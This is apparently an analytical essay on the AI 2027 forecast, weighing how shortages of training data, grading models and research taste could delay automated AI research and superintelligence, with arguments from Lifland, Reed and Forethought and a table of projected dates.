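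Removing the recordings could delay the story by anywhere from zero to several years. If they are essential, the later dates will probably slip by more than the first one. Lifland thinks spending on chips and researchers can't keep growing at its current pace into the 2030s, so a company that reaches the first step only then will improve more slowly afterward. He also thinks that if automated coding takes longer to arrive, the later steps will probably take longer too, because the delay would suggest that progress needs more work than he assumed.

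**Models that judge subjective work.** Without these models, OpenBrain could still train on code that has tests and pay experts to grade the rest. The table suggests that relying on experts would be manageable in March but would severely slow research by September. If grading kept 5% of the work at human speed, the multiplier could never exceed 20. Research would still be very fast, but well short of the pace in the story, unless OpenBrain could replace most of the human judgement with other evidence, such as experimental results.

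**Automatic environment building.** OpenBrain is least likely to miss this step, since models were already building training environments in bulk by 2026. If it did, it could go back to having people build them. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites the vendor Mechanize, which describes one of its engineers spending a week building an environment to fix one observed weakness in a model. At that rate, 1,000 engineers would need ten weeks to build 10,000 environments. That would delay the events of spring 2027 by a couple of months and cost little compared with what OpenBrain spends on computing.

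Without better **research taste**, the story would slow down at about the point it reaches in the summer of 2027. A company that could code anything instantly would still have to choose which experiments to run on its limited chips. Lifland recalled that in the newer model, unlimited coding gives a speed-up of about 15 times if research taste and computing for experiments stay the same. The story's multiplier is 10 in June and 25 in August.

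In Lifland's simplified account, progress then keeps accelerating without more chips if one number, M, is greater than another, β. M is how many tenfold increases in research output a company gets, through better taste, when its AI software becomes ten times as efficient. β is how many tenfold increases in accumulated research the company needs to make that software ten times as efficient.

Suppose β is 1, so each tenfold gain in efficiency takes ten times as much accumulated research as the one before. If M is 1.5, research output rises about 32-fold with each gain, and the next gain takes about a third as long. If M is 0.5, output rises only about threefold, and the next gain takes about three times as long. If AI's taste lags behind its other abilities because there is little to train it on, M will be lower, and progress could slow down instead of accelerating.

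Lifland's group estimates M partly from surveys of how much researchers' taste varies, and partly from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability in other fields. But AI training has already worked in those fields, so they probably had better data and clearer grading than research taste does, and the estimate may be too optimistic. Lifland said that how quickly AIs gain research taste as they become more capable "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least".

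### Uneven abilities and paid experts

Critics who expect data to determine the pace of AI progress often begin by pointing out that AI's abilities are uneven. Reed notes that models can beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. He thinks this is because models get good at what they have had the chance to practise, not because they have accumulated general intelligence. He therefore sees no reason for the gaps to close by themselves once AI research is automated.

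The companies' spending seems to support him. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Reed quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who takes such behaviour as a hint that the companies expect their models to keep generalising poorly. A system that learned like a talented graduate wouldn't need so many worked examples.

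This is fair evidence that models learned inefficiently in 2026, but weaker evidence about where the limit is. Hospitals spend years training junior doctors who learn well, because practice is worth paying for. The cost of training a model in each new field would be better evidence. If it takes $50 million of expert work to make a model good at accounting, and then another $50 million each for tax law and insurance, the companies are filling gaps one at a time. If tax law then costs $20 million and insurance $5 million, the models are generalising, even if total spending rises as the companies add more fields.

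Reed's more serious objection is that for most work there may be no data that a model could learn from efficiently. Programmers leave a record of their work as text. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. As he puts it, there is "no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of start-up funding). He compares training on such material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Some of the evidence doesn't exist until people respond to a product, a policy or a candidate, so he doubts that a company could simulate it in a datacentre.

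His argument affects the end of the *AI 2027* timetable much more than the beginning. He treats coding as the exception and argues against the idea that automated AI research soon leads to superintelligence in everything. AI could become a superhuman coder in March and a superhuman AI researcher in August without contradicting him. He would object to the steps in November and December, when OpenBrain's AI surpasses experts in fields it never trained for and then becomes superintelligent.

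### Why a shortage might only slow things down

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the fullest reply to the critics. Its article isn't a wholly independent check on *AI 2027*, since Forethought thanks Lifland for his comments. But Forethought concedes more than the scenario does, because it thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of code to train on but much less material that demonstrates research taste, so companies might have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the researchers' work. Forethought is more confident about what happens after AI research is automated.

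It first points out that data work already counts as progress in algorithms. Forecasters measure software progress by how much less computing a company needs to reach the same ability, and better data may explain a large part of that gain. Reed cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who think better data explains most of the gain. On this view, leaving out a separate term for data does no harm, because the trend already includes its effect.

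That is a good answer to the criticism that the forecasters overlooked data. It also means that the trend has depended on people, because companies have improved their data largely by drawing on experts' existing skill. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples than any that exist, by thinking for longer or setting itself harder problems. Forethought expects this to be harder, but points out that RL can already produce better work than people can.

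AI would also have less written material to learn from when it invents a new method. It knows today's methods from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, but the only explanation of the new one may be a few papers it wrote itself. A model that learns slowly can't master much from those, and could even be worse at research with the new method than with the old one. A company can have the model write thousands of examples that use the new method, but that takes time and computing.

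Forethought argues that these problems slow every stage of an intelligence explosion by about the same proportion, so later stages are still faster than earlier ones. It thinks they are unlikely to more than double the total time. In *AI 2027*, doubling the nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence would move the end of the story from December 2027 to September 2028.

The timetable depends on whether data problems delay each stage in proportion to its length or by a fixed amount. Suppose four stages of progress would take 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 months without data problems, and later stages keep halving. If each stage takes 50% longer, the total is about 11 months, and the fifth stage takes less than two weeks. If each stage instead needs an extra month of human work that can't be sped up, the total is almost the same, but the fifth stage takes about five weeks and no later stage can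 take less than a month. Writing synthetic examples of a new method should get faster as AI does, so that delay is probably proportional. Waiting for customers, voters or patients to react is closer to a fixed delay.

A company may also be able to start without data about the whole economy. It can watch AI research directly, because it does that work itself, and build tasks for whatever its models do badly. If those models then discover a much more efficient way to learn, they can use it in other fields. Forethought distinguishes between a trained model, which often does badly outside its field, and the method that trained it. For example, a network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method mastered both games.

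Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give AI about 300 years of experience of that job. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion. This is slower than in *AI 2027*, where Agent-5 needs no such recordings.

Reed doubts that AIs in a datacentre could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Forethought proposes that they develop the method on some computer tasks and test it on very different ones, such as games and accounting software. This seems a sound test for office work, and 1,000 accountants with screen recorders would supply much of what Reed says is missing. The test is less convincing for work that few people do or that takes years to show results, such as being president.

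One commenter on Forethought's article raised a problem that comes earlier. Good research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so an AI may need to learn about as efficiently as a person before it can have such taste. If so, the company needs the efficient learner to run the research that is supposed to discover it. Many fast AIs may be able to get around this, but it is a serious objection to the order of events in *AI 2027*, where efficient learning comes last.

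### How close reality has come to the story's pace

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario by comparing the speed of real progress with the speed in the story. It first put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later at 75%, and then at 70–90%. The table shows what each grade would mean for the timetable if that pace had held since April 2025 and continued to the end of the story.

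| Pace compared with the story | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 75% | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| 70% | December 2027 | January 2029 |
| 65% | March 2028 | May 2029 |

These are good grades for a story that many readers considered absurdly fast. Even at 65%, the superhuman coder arrives only a year late.

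Kokotajlo and Lifland don't get their own forecasts by stretching the story like this. At the time of the AXRP interview, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone than a superhuman coder, was 2029. Lifland's was about 2032, though he thought he might bring it forward. Lifland's median for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence was two years, compared with nine months in the story, and he gave roughly a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten years.

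High grades are also little evidence that the training steps are right. All the grades come from before January 2027, when those steps begin. Up to then the scenario mostly extends existing trends, so a good grade shows that the trends continued, but not why they did or whether AI can take over the work behind them.

Two companies could both be moving at 75% of the story's pace in 2026 for different reasons. One might double the number of expert-written tasks it buys each year, while the other's models learn more and more from each task. Their pace would diverge only later, when the first company needed tasks that take experts a year to complete, or that no expert could do.
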